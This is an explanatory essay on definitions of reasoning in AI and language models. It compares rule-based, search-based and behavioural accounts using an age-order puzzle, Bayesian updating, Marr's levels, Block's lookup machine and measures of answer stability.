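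It isn't entirely clear how strict Lawrence and Maasch's exactness requirement is. Their definition of validity applies to single steps, so someone who makes one slip in a long calculation has taken one invalid step and many valid ones. But they also write that validity requires each rule to be *always* executed exactly. On that reading, one slip would make the person's other steps invalid too. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference handles slips better, because it allows a rule to be built into a system that sometimes lacks the memory to apply it. Lawrence and Maasch say they make no claims about natural intelligence, which avoids the problem for humans but not for machines that are reliable but imperfect.

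### Deduction and Bayesian updating

Deduction is a special case of this scheme in which the system receives all its evidence at the start, the inference rules never change, and the system adds beliefs but never retracts them.

Other kinds of reasoning, such as the inference that Tim and Harry are friends again, need rules for withdrawing beliefs. Lawrence and Maasch use nonmonotonic logic for these cases, in which new information can lead a system to retract a belief or revise a rule. This also lets their scheme include Harman's point that reasoning may mean giving up a premise.

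In Bayesian updating, the belief is a probability, the evidence is new data, and the rule is Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the probability of a hypothesis before the data *D* come in, and $p(\theta \mid D)$ is its probability afterwards. Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads, and you start out giving each possibility a probability of 0.5. The coin comes up heads. A two-headed coin would always do this and a fair one would do it half the time, so the probability that the coin has two heads rises to

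$$\frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

This number is the prior belief for the next toss, and a second head raises it to 0.8. If the coin came from a box in which 99 per cent of coins are fair, 0.5 was a poor starting belief, so each update is valid but not sound.

Many statistical programs can't calculate Bayes' rule exactly, so they use an approximation. Lawrence and Maasch allow for this, since an approximation method can itself be a rule that the program applies exactly. Whether such a program reasons validly therefore depends on whether it is supposed to follow Bayes' rule or the approximation method.

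### Does every computation count?

The same argument applies to any computation. A program that takes one state and produces the next computes some function exactly, whatever it does. If that function is in the rule set, every step the program takes is valid. A thermostat applies a rule about temperatures, and a calculator with a faulty chip applies the rules of faulty arithmetic. It therefore seems that everything reasons, or at least every working machine does.

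Lawrence and Maasch accept much of this. In their appendix, they count any hard-coded algorithm as a reasoning process with fixed rules, and give the example of a program that answers "4" to every question, which they say meets the standard "vacuously". The program is also sound in the rare cases where the correct answer is 4, if we describe its rule as a claim about that one question.

The appendix also treats next-token prediction as reasoning, using a very simple language model that looks only at the previous word. It estimates the probability of the next word by counting how often pairs of words occur in its training text:

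$$p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}) = \frac{C(w_{t-1} w_t)}{C(w_{t-1})}$$

If "older" occurs 1,000 times and "than" follows it 900 times, the probability of "than" after "older" is 0.9. The model always picks the most likely word. Lawrence and Maasch treat the prompt as evidence, each predicted word as a belief and the finished text as the conclusion. The process is valid even if the text is false, because its rules concern how often words go together, not what is true.

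Such a model can't solve the age puzzle by combining the premises, because it has no access to the first sentence when it reaches the second, but it still passes the test of validity. Lawrence and Maasch describe large language models as a more complex instance of next-token prediction, so a large language model seems to pass too if its rule is "calculate the next-token probabilities with this network, then pick a token". The rule can include picking at random, since they allow rules that deal with chance.

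Yet they also say that some existing systems merely imitate reasoning. The two claims are compatible only if they concern different sets of rules. For example, a language model may follow its next-token rule exactly while following the transitivity rule only roughly. We can therefore judge whether a system reasons validly only after specifying which rules it should be applying.

Lawrence and Maasch ask researchers to identify the rules, beliefs and evidence in a given system. In a checklist, they also ask where the rules came from, whether each new belief provably results from applying a rule exactly, and whether the process is useful and goes beyond "standard ML inference" (running a trained model). These requests would exclude the program that always answers "4", but they are advice about good research, not part of the definition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition excludes more, because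 its rules may refer only to the form of a representation and to logical words. That restriction would probably also exclude Bayes' rule, which works on numbers, so adding it to Lawrence and Maasch's definition would not be an easy fix.

The definition is more useful if the researcher chooses the rules before looking at the results. Suppose a researcher claims that a model always applies the transitivity rule exactly. They can test this by changing the names in a puzzle, reversing the order of its sentences or adding people. A single failure refutes the claim, but success in every test doesn't prove it. In *What is AI reasoning?*, the slides of their ICML talk, Lawrence and Maasch (2026) quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence.

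Lawrence and Maasch agree that a model that is right often enough sometimes doesn't need a guarantee of validity. But they point out that a benchmark covers a limited number of cases, and that rare events, adversarial attacks or unfamiliar data can expose failures it missed. In medicine or policing, they want validity guaranteed. Validity alone would give patients little protection, since a system can apply a dangerous rule exactly, but with validity guaranteed, people would only have to check whether the rules, beliefs and evidence are true.

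### Reasoning as search

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as a search for a connection, through intermediate concepts, between the concepts in the input and those in the output. They base this definition on choosing the next step and deciding when to stop, which Lawrence and Maasch treat as external to reasoning. They trace the idea to John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that when the mind can't compare two ideas directly, it has to search for their agreement or disagreement with the help of other ideas.

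Formally, the system receives an input *x* and passes through a series of states:

$$s_1 = f_1(x), \quad s_2 = f_2(s_1), \quad \ldots, \quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1})$$

At each step it chooses the function $f_t$ on the basis of the previous state. It stops at the first state for which a test *H* gives

$$H(x, s_k) = 1$$

which indicates that it has reached the goal. Both the choice of functions and the number of steps *k* must depend on the input. A program that always applies the same three functions in the same order takes several steps, but it isn't searching.

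A search can solve the age puzzle by starting with the last person named and repeatedly moving to someone older. The first state is Cara. The system looks for a statement that someone is older than Cara, and moves to Ben. It does the same for Ben and moves to Ann. It finds no statement that anyone is older than Ann, so *H* gives 1 and the search stops with *k* = 3. Each state must also include the puzzle's statements, because each function takes only the previous state as input. In a puzzle about a thousand people, the same search could take a thousand steps.

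Requiring a system to choose among functions doesn't separate search from a fixed routine, because any system that does so can be redescribed as applying one larger function, which takes the state and does whatever the chosen function would have done. For example, the search through the age puzzle can be described as applying "move to someone older than the current person" at every step. The stopping point is therefore what separates search from a fixed routine, since in a search it depends on what the system finds along the way.

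This covers some processes that don't look like reasoning. Someone who tries every key on a ring until the door opens has a way of choosing the next key and a test for when to stop, but doesn't use one key to infer anything about the next. Nwadike and colleagues list looking up a file and hunting for an objective in a video game as searches of this form. Their verbal definition might exclude the key example, since keys aren't concepts that connect a question with an answer, but their formal definition has no such condition.

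Lawrence and Maasch distinguish search from reasoning, and quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon to explain the difference. Simon describes a program that starts from axioms and applies rules of inference until it reaches a theorem. The program is searching because it tries to find a path to the theorem, and it is also reasoning because each new statement follows logically from earlier ones. Simon associates search with discovery and reasoning with proof. Someone who already has the proof and goes through it line by line would be reasoning without searching.

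Neither definition requires written reasoning. Lawrence and Maasch regard chain of thought as a way of expressing steps, and note that a stream of consciousness could be put into words just as well. Nwadike and colleagues agree that reasoning can happen internally. They point out that Stephen Hawking could still reason after he lost his speech, though other people couldn't have accessed his reasoning without a device that spoke for him. They want researchers to study written steps partly because these give others access to the reasoning, and partly because transformers are limited in what they can do without them.

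### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The theorists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal compared transformers with circuits to define precisely the limit on consecutive steps in a forward pass. Nwadike and colleagues rely on their results. A circuit is a network of simple gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to the number of steps that must happen in sequence. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1.

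TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the precision of a transformer's numbers grows only logarithmically with the input's length, everything it can compute in a single forward pass is in this class. A longer prompt increases the amount of parallel computation at each layer but doesn't add layers.

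A transformer with a fixed depth doesn't seem able to carry out a search whose length grows with the input. This argument depends on the assumption, which complexity theorists generally make, that some such problems lie outside TC⁰. A transformer can get around the limit by writing intermediate results. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that, in an idealised setting, a transformer that may write *t*(*n*) tokens for an input of length *n* can simulate any computation of *t*(*n*) steps on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The transformer can also determine when to stop by producing the token that ends the response.

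According to Nwadike and colleagues, later work by Merrill and others found the same limit in architectures such as Mamba, which carries a state from token to token. They attribute this to a trade-off. Networks are fast to train on modern hardware if they do most of their work in parallel, but a network designed this way can't take as many consecutive steps as some inputs need.

This is a limit on how computation scales, so it doesn't imply that a model fails on short problems. A network with dozens of layers may well be able to take the two or three steps that the age puzzle needs. Nwadike and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no notion of sequential steps within a forward pass. The layers are sequential steps, but the network can't add more of them for a harder input. Written reasoning is also limited in practice, so "unbounded" search is an idealisation, because every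 real model has a maximum text length.

Some tasks that people would solve by search can be solved without it. To find the oldest of a thousand people in the puzzle, a model could follow the chain from one person to the next, or it could check everyone at once and rule out anyone described as younger than somebody else. The second method would leave only the oldest person, and it would take the same number of consecutive steps as with three people. If the question were instead whether the tenth person is older than the seven-hundredth, and the statements came in a random order, there would be no equally obvious shortcut. So a correct answer, even to a very large puzzle, doesn't necessarily show that the model searched, unless someone has shown that the question can't be answered in parallel.

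### Memorization, "comprehension" and one-step deductions

Nwadike and colleagues contrast reasoning with two other ways to get a right answer. One is memorization, in which a model reproduces almost exactly text it has seen before. It tends to fail if the wording changes more than slightly. Their example is a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, about the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has seen the definition can recall "appeal to ignorance", but a person who has never come across the term couldn't work it out.

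Nwadike and colleagues use "comprehension" for answers that need no search, although the word normally suggests understanding. Comprehension in their sense survives rewording because it relies on associations between words. In one question, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". The strong association between "people" and "populated" is enough to answer it.

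Nwadike and colleagues give an example of a question that requires reasoning. The question describes a study in which a special education programme helped children aged 3 to 5, and asks what is wrong with concluding that a similar programme would help all children. The right option is that many of the children had already received some other education, which the investigators didn't know. According to Nwadike and colleagues, a model has to search through possible interpretations to find this answer, and can't rely on memorization or comprehension alone.

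That can't be true of the question itself, as their own discussion of contamination shows. Contamination means that test questions, or very similar ones, were in a model's training data. A model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain kind may have to reason to solve the fourth. If it has seen 10,000, it may solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern, and if it has seen that very problem, it may remember the answer. So the labels describe how a particular model solves a question, and we can't tell which label is right from the question alone.

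A one-step deduction is harder to classify. Suppose a model reads "Zorb is older than Quill. Quill is older than Mave" and concludes in a single forward pass that Zorb is older than Mave. If it has never seen the names, it can't have memorised the answer or learned an association between Zorb and Mave. It also isn't searching, at least if it performs the same fixed sequence of operations for every such pair of sentences. Nwadike and colleagues introduce reasoning as what remains after setting aside memorization and comprehension. The deduction should count as reasoning on that account, but not if reasoning is defined as search.

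They could reply that the formula allows *k* to be 1, and that a system that takes one step on an easy puzzle but would have taken more on a harder one is still deciding when to stop. The same deduction would then count as reasoning in one system but not in another, depending on what each would do with a different puzzle. This may be reasonable for their purpose, which is evaluation. A short deduction is weak evidence that a system can work through a long problem, and someone testing a model for use in mathematics will care most about long problems.

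As a definition of reasoning, though, it is too narrow. Inferring "Zorb is older than Mave" from the two premises is a clear case of reasoning, provided that the premises led to the conclusion. Even the passage from Descartes that Nwadike and colleagues quote to support their distinction describes deduction as inferring what follows necessarily from things known with certainty, with no minimum number of steps. Lawrence and Maasch require only one step. Variable stopping is better seen as an additional ability that a system needs to solve problems of any length.

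### Five cases

The definitions disagree most about very simple processes. A lookup table that stores the answer to every puzzle it will ever receive applies the rule "return the stored answer" exactly, so it reasons validly by that rule but doesn't reason at all by the rules of age order. Neither the table nor a single Bayesian update, which just applies one formula, meets Nwadike and colleagues' definition, because neither searches. But someone who keeps tossing the coin from the earlier example until they are at least 95 per cent sure either way would meet it. They could stop after five heads in a row or as soon as they saw a tail.

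All of these definitions allow a system to reason and still reach a wrong answer, provided that the test *H* is the system's own check. If *H* were true only when the system had reached the goal, a search that stopped at a wrong answer would never satisfy it. Nwadike and colleagues must mean the system's own check, since they also want to measure whether the steps and the answer are correct. For Lawrence and Maasch, a wrong answer at the end of a search means that a step was invalid, that a rule, belief or piece of evidence was false, or that the stopping rule accepted something that didn't answer the question.

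| Case | Broad definitions | Lawrence and Maasch | Nwadike and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with stored answers | Not for Bottou, since the question isn't new; unclear for Huang and Chang and for Mondorf and Plank | Yes if looking up the answer is the stated rule; no if the stated rules are those of age order | No; this is memorization |
| Theorem prover that looks for a proof | Yes | Yes; also sound if the axioms and rules are true | Yes |
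| One-step deduction in a single forward pass | Yes, if the conclusion comes from the premises | Yes, if the network applies the inference rule exactly | No, unless the system could have taken more steps on a harder problem |
| Single Bayesian update | Yes | Yes, even from a bad starting probability | No; repeated updating with a stopping test would count |
| Long search that ends in a wrong answer | Yes, though for Huang and Chang only if it was logical and systematic | Yes, if every step applied a rule exactly | Yes, if *H* is the system's own check |

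## What is reasoning behaviour, and how does it differ from performance and mechanism?

On most of these definitions, whether a system reasons depends on how it reaches its answer. Researchers who study reasoning in language models often say they study "reasoning behaviour", but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

Mondorf and Plank take the word "behaviour" from behavioural psychology, where it means an organism's response to a stimulus. They replace the organism with a system and the stimulus with a reasoning task, so reasoning behaviour is the system's "computed response" to the task, particularly its "actions, expressions and underlying mechanisms exhibited during the reasoning process". For the age puzzle, this covers the name the model outputs, any steps it writes, and the network activity that produces both.

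They contrast this with reasoning performance, which is how often, or how efficiently, a system reaches the right conclusions. Suppose two models each solve 90 out of 100 age puzzles. One fails on the ten puzzles with the most people, and the other fails on the ten in which the first person named isn't the oldest. Their performance is the same, but the second model seems to just return the first name. We can see this from which answers are wrong, without examining either network's internals, so even final answers can reveal something about behaviour if we don't reduce them to a score.

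### Does behaviour include the mechanism?

The phrase "underlying mechanisms" makes Mondorf and Plank's definition awkward, because people usually contrast observable behaviour with the hidden mechanism that explains it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) follows this usage when it describes research on the insides of neural networks. Researchers want to explain the network's behaviour on some task, and the mechanism is the part of the network that causes that behaviour. If behaviour already included the mechanism, the mechanism would be part of what it is supposed to explain.

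Biologists have no agreed definition of behaviour either. Levitis, Lidicker and Freund (2009), in *Behavioural biologists do not agree on what constitutes behaviour*, found more than 25 definitions in the literature. They then surveyed 174 people, mostly professionals, through three scientific societies concerned with behaviour. Respondents judged whether 20 examples were behaviour, such as a spider building a web and a rabbit growing thicker fur in winter, and whether they agreed with 13 general statements about behaviour. More than half contradicted themselves. Of the 24 people who agreed that behaviour always involves muscles, 18 also counted a sponge pumping water to gather food as behaviour, although sponges have no muscles.

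Levitis and colleagues' definition covers the coordinated responses of whole living organisms but not the information processing behind them. They argue that it would be illogical to include thinking while excluding other internal processing, such as hormonal feedback. They admit that about 80 per cent of their respondents disagreed, counting as behaviour a person's decision to do nothing tomorrow if it rains. So Mondorf and Plank's broad use of the term isn't eccentric, though someone who counts a decision as behaviour might not count the neural activity involved in making it.

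A more recent usage applies the term to recognisable moves in written reasoning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, pick out four of them. Their main task is a number game called Countdown, in which a player might have to reach 32 using 25, 30, 3 and 4. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On the way there, a model might make any of these moves:

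- Verification: "30 + 3 is 33, which isn't 32."
- Backtracking: "Adding won't work, so I'll try multiplying instead."
- Subgoal setting: "First I'll try to make 8."
- Backward chaining: "32 is 8 × 4, so I need to get 8 from the other three numbers."

According to *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), other studies of reasoning models use the same four categories. Researchers typically have another language model label the steps, which requires fairly detailed rules. In the labelling instructions from *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a step counts as backtracking only if it reverses course. Finding that an approach has failed counts as verification, and switching to another approach counts as backtracking.

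A model can stop writing out a move of this kind and still do something like it. Early in training, one model that Gandhi and colleagues studied wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on any of them, which Gandhi and colleagues call implicit checking. Someone who counts moves in the text would report that verification had declined, but on Mondorf and Plank's definition the model may be verifying as much as before.

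The terms become less consistent when researchers look for these moves inside the network. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) links each "reasoning behavior" to a direction in the space of hidden states, which is roughly a pattern in the numbers the network computes. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses a similar technique to sort sentences into a few groups by their hidden states, and calls the groups "reasoning mechanisms". A reader who saw only the two labels would assume they meant quite different things.

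"Reasoning behaviour" therefore has three current senses: everything about how a system reaches its conclusion, its observable outputs only, and particular moves in its written reasoning. The second is the most useful for comparing systems, because it lets us say that two models behave the same way and then ask whether they reach their outputs in the same way. Under the first, two models with different mechanisms would behave differently even if their outputs matched, and we would need another word for what they have in common.

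### Marr's three levels

The distinction between behaviour and mechanism leaves out the procedure, which is neither an output nor a part of the network. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) gave the standard account of where the procedure fits. He argued that understanding an information-processing machine requires understanding it at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register to explain them.

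The most abstract level describes what the machine does and why. A cash register, for example, adds rather than multiplies because of what we expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether we pay for them together or in two piles, and refunding an item should cancel its cost. Marr points out that these conditions together define addition.

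The middle level consists of a representation, which is a way of writing down the information, and an algorithm, which is a series of steps for transforming it. The register might use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The choice of representation matters because it makes some things easy to find and others hard. In decimal, it is easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but not whether it is a power of 2. The reverse is true in binary.

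The lowest level is the physical realisation, and very different devices can carry out the same algorithm. Marr mentions a computer that was made from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, and plays noughts and crosses using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

In the puzzle about Ann, Ben and Cara, the task is to find the oldest person. The answer shouldn't change if we swap the two sentences or add a fourth person who is younger than Cara. These conditions don't fully define the task, but they show that returning the first name in the puzzle is a different task, even though it gives the same answer on the original wording.

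At the middle level, a solver could store the premises as a list of pairs, "Ann–Ben" and "Ben–Cara", and strike out everyone who appears second. Or it could arrange the three people in a line by age and read off the name at one end. The line takes more work to build, especially if the sentences are out of order, but the solver can then use it to answer "Who is youngest?" and "Is Ann older than Cara?" with little extra work. At the lowest level, the solver might be a brain, a pencil and paper, or a computer.

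Marr's levels don't exactly match the answer, the written reasoning, the procedure and the mechanism. The procedure belongs to the middle level. The mechanism, meaning the layers and attention weights that produce an answer, is closest to the lowest level because it carries out the procedure, but it isn't quite hardware, since the same network can run on different chips. Written reasoning has no level of its own. It is part of the output and, if the model uses it, also a place where the procedure stores intermediate results.

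Although the procedure isn't visible, behaviour can provide evidence about it. Marr observes that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio concluded, mainly from experiments on how people see rather than from evidence about neurons, that the brain doesn't use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes.

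The same approach can distinguish two good procedures that give the same answer to the original age puzzle. Suppose the question is still who is oldest, but the premises are "Ann is older than Ben" and "Cara is older than Dan", which aren't enough to determine the answer. A solver that eliminates everyone who is younger than somebody else will be left with Ann and Cara, while a solver that looks for someone older than all the others will find nobody. Results like this can rule out a procedure, but they can't prove that a system uses a particular one, because another procedure might fail in the same places.

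### Competence and performance

Not every failure is evidence about the procedure. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when asked to show that knowledge. Performance in this sense is closer to what Mondorf and Plank call behaviour than to what they call performance, which is a score. For example, native English speakers know how to conjugate "swim", but sometimes say "I swimmed" by a slip of the tongue. They also know how clauses fit together, but limited memory makes them struggle with sentences that pack one clause inside another, such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped".

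Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers often neglect this distinction when they compare people with machines. He takes his model from psychologists who study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. They knew something about gravity but were too clumsy to show it when handling toys. Other differences remain even when the test is fairer. A chimpanzee can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the competence for language and not just the right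 vocal tract.

Firestone wants comparisons between humans and machines to be "species-fair" in the same way, and suggests three ways to achieve this. His examples come from image recognition.

One way to compare programs with people is to give the programs human limits. Researchers can change a photograph of a cat so slightly that people don't notice, yet a program labels it a dog. When Elsayed and colleagues designed changes that had to fool programs viewing the image through a simulated retina, the altered cats looked doglike to people too. So the first result doesn't prove that programs process images entirely differently from people.

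Researchers can also give people the machine's limits. Some programs label patterns of meaningless noise "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar choice, people agreed with the program more often than they would have by chance.

A fair comparison between people and programs sometimes requires different test materials for each. People can recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a certain point. A program's accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, which researchers had chosen to suit people. The program's accuracy also dropped sharply on patches chosen to suit it.

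None of this explained why nine image-recognition networks could learn to judge whether one shape was inside another, but did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, even after training. People find the second task trivial, and they had the same two possible answers as the networks, so Firestone concludes that there was a real difference between people and the networks of that period. This difference may not apply to machines in general.

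Millière and Buckner stress that a language model's performance can differ from its competence in both directions. A model can succeed without competence, for example because the test questions were in its training data, or fail despite having it. Suppose a model has to solve an age puzzle about forty people by replying with a single name and no written steps. If it gets the answer wrong, it may be unable to combine premises at all, or it may run out of layers before it has combined enough of them. Letting it write out the steps would help distinguish these explanations. A fair comparison with people would then let them use pencil and paper, or forbid written steps for both. Most people would do badly on this puzzle in their heads. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring machines against an inflated picture of what humans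 can do.

A model's defenders could blame every failure on some constraint. Firestone's examples show how to prevent this. Anyone who blames a constraint should say what it is and what would happen without it, as researchers did when they replaced speech with signs for Nim. Which limits count as mere constraints remains a matter of judgement. Limited memory doesn't count against a person's knowledge of grammar, and a network's limited number of layers seems similar. But someone who wants to know whether the network can solve long puzzles unaided has no reason to disregard its number of layers.

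### Block's lookup machine

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even perfect behaviour would not be enough to show intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. On his view, testing a system on every possible question, with every comparison made fair, would still not be enough to show that it thinks or reasons.

Block was criticizing a version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so he first improved the test by removing them. Under the improved version, a system is intelligent if it can give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Block then described a machine that would satisfy this definition without being intelligent.

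English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that someone could type in an hour. Imagine that a huge team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It can continue this way for the whole hour.

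Block writes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun in advance. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

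Psychologism doesn't require machines to work the way people do. Block imagines Martians who hold conversations, write journal articles and make films just as we do but turn out to process information very differently. He thinks it would be chauvinist to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as searching a list of ready-made replies, rule out intelligence. So a language model's mechanism could differ greatly from a human brain's, and that difference alone wouldn't be evidence that the model doesn't reason.

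The best-known objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block takes an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter. The definition he attacks is a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a single possible counterexample refutes a claim of that kind, even if physics forbids anyone from building it.

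Someone could repair the definition by requiring a system to give sensible replies without needing astronomical resources. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought the task of intelligence is to avoid such an explosion in resources. But Block observes that this repair adds a condition on what happens inside the system, which is what he was arguing for. He also doubts that the condition would work. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until after the test, a version of his machine that needs fewer resources might pass. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might fail, since our own methods may only postpone it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour counts against it. If so, the example doesn't show that internal processes matter.

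Even if Block is right about what intelligence is, the size of the table greatly affects what we can learn from behaviour in practice. If age puzzles draw on 1,000 names, a table of answers to puzzles with three people and two sentences in either order needs 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 2, or about 2 billion, entries, which would fit on an ordinary computer. With ten people and nine sentences in any order, the table needs about $3.5 \times 10^{35}$ entries. A system that reliably solves randomly chosen ten-person puzzles can't be looking up stored answers to all of them. It must have a more compact procedure, though that could still be a shortcut that works only for puzzles of this form.

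The same goes for language models in general. Millière and Buckner call them "not Blockheads in a literal sense", because they produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. They therefore can't be using a complete lookup table, but they could still be using a mixture of memorised answers and rules of thumb. Block thought that a hybrid with a smaller table and a bag of tricks might converse as well as most people.

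### Four kinds of evaluation

If several procedures could produce the same behaviour, researchers need other evidence to distinguish them. Mondorf and Plank sort methods for studying reasoning behaviour into four kinds, which differ in what the investigator can observe.

Conclusion-based evaluation assesses final answers. It takes little effort and is easy to repeat, and it can reveal more than a score if investigators analyse the errors or the probabilities the model gave to the other answers. Rationale-based evaluation assesses the written reasoning, typically by checking whether each step follows from earlier ones. Some researchers translate the steps into formal logic so that a program can check them, but this works only if the text has a regular format. Otherwise, a person or another model has to read it.

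In interactive evaluation, the tester reacts to what the model does, and might choose harder puzzles after each success or challenge an answer. If the model has answered "Ann", the tester could give it a good reason to switch to "Ben" by saying "Actually, Ben is older than Ann", or could ask "Are you sure?" without giving a reason. This can show whether the answer depends on the premises or on pressure from the user. But interactive evaluation costs more, and its results are hard to reproduce because every conversation goes differently.

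Mechanistic evaluation examines attention patterns, hidden states and the roles of particular layers, and sometimes alters them to see how the answer changes. It takes a lot of computing power, and the findings may not carry over to other tasks or models. If behaviour is defined as output, this kind of evaluation studies the causes of behaviour rather than behaviour itself. Mondorf and Plank can include it because their definition covers mechanisms.

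| Kind of evaluation | What investigators observe | What they still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion-based | Final answers and sometimes their probabilities | The procedure, from the pattern of right and wrong answers |
| Rationale-based | Written reasoning | Whether the model used the written steps to reach its answer |
| Interactive | Answers and written reasoning as the task or conversation changes | The procedure, from how the model responds to each change |
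| Mechanistic | Parts of the mechanism and the effects of changing them | Which procedure those parts carry out, and whether they do so on other puzzles |

No kind of evaluation observes the procedure directly. Even someone who could read every number in the network would still have to infer that a certain pattern stands for "Ann is older than Cara" and that the model uses it to choose a name. Marr urged "extreme caution" about inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons, particularly when it is unclear what the system needs to represent and compute. For the age puzzle, that means listing the candidate procedures before looking for answers, written steps or hidden states that would distinguish them.

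## What can a model's final answers show about its reasoning?

Final answers can distinguish between strategies if the tester chooses puzzles on which the strategies give different answers. In the age puzzle, for example, a solver could derive the order of ages from the premises, name the first person mentioned, or name the person who never comes straight after "than". The last strategy often works because "X is older than Y" puts the younger person after "than". The table shows the answer each strategy produces to "Who is oldest?" for three wordings of the same facts.

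| Wording | Derive the order | Name the first person mentioned | Name the person who never follows "than" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann is older than Ben. Ben is older than Cara." | Ann | Ann | Ann |
| "Ben is older than Cara. Ann is older than Ben." | Ann | Ben (wrong) | Ann |
| "Ben is younger than Ann. Cara is younger than Ben." | Ann | Ben (wrong) | Cara (wrong) |

All three strategies give the right answer on the original wording, so a right answer there is no evidence for one over another. Only derivation gives the right answer in every row.

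But "Ann" is the right answer in every row, so a program that always prints "Ann" would also get full marks. A good test therefore includes changes that alter the answer as well as changes that preserve it. If the premises are "Cara is older than Ben. Ben is older than Ann", the answer is Cara, but the program still prints "Ann".

A more complex shortcut would still get all four wordings right. A model could name the person who never follows "than" if the sentences contain "older", and the person who never comes before "than" if they contain "younger". This rule gives no clear answer when the sentences mix the two words, as in "Ann is older than Ben. Cara is younger than Ben." Someone could add to the rule to handle such cases, but after enough additions, a model following it would be keeping track of who is older than whom, and it would be odd to still call the rule a shortcut.

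Wrong answers are most informative when they match a prediction. A model that answers "Ben" for both the second and third rows is probably naming the first person mentioned, whereas a single "Ben" in twenty attempts may just be a random error.

### Two measures of stability

Language models produce probabilities, so a model can pass or fail such a test to some degree. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) defines two measures that allow for this. In the paper, $\kappa(\cdot \mid x)$ denotes a model's next-token probabilities after a text *x*.

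The first measure, epsilon, concerns rewrites that preserve the logic of the text, such as swapping the premises. If *T* is a set of such rewrites, then for every rewrite *t* in the set,

$$\text{TV}\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon_T$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose a model gives Ann, Ben and Cara probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 on the original puzzle, and 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04 after someone swaps the premises. The distance is

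$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.20 + 0.20 + 0\big) = 0.20$$

so epsilon is at least 0.20 for this model.

The other measure, delta, concerns conclusions that follow from the text by some rule *r*, such as modus ponens. For every text *x* and every conclusion *y* that follows from it by that rule,

$$\kappa(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta_r$$

After the swap, the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.70, so delta is at least 0.30 for the rule that solves the puzzle.

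If a rewrite changes the names to Dan, Eve and Finn, a perfect solver's output should change too, so the tester has to translate the names back before comparing outputs. Delta requires a question that picks out one conclusion, because probability is split between the conclusions the model could write. "Ann is older than Cara" and "Cara is younger than Ann" both follow from the premises, but they can't both have a probability near 1 as the model's next output.

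Reasoning models are also harder to test in practice, because they write a long text before the answer and that text differs from one attempt to the next. The tester has to collect many responses and count the answers. With 25 responses, a model whose true success rate is 70 per cent will often score between 52 and 88 per cent, so a small shift in the score is weak evidence of a real change.

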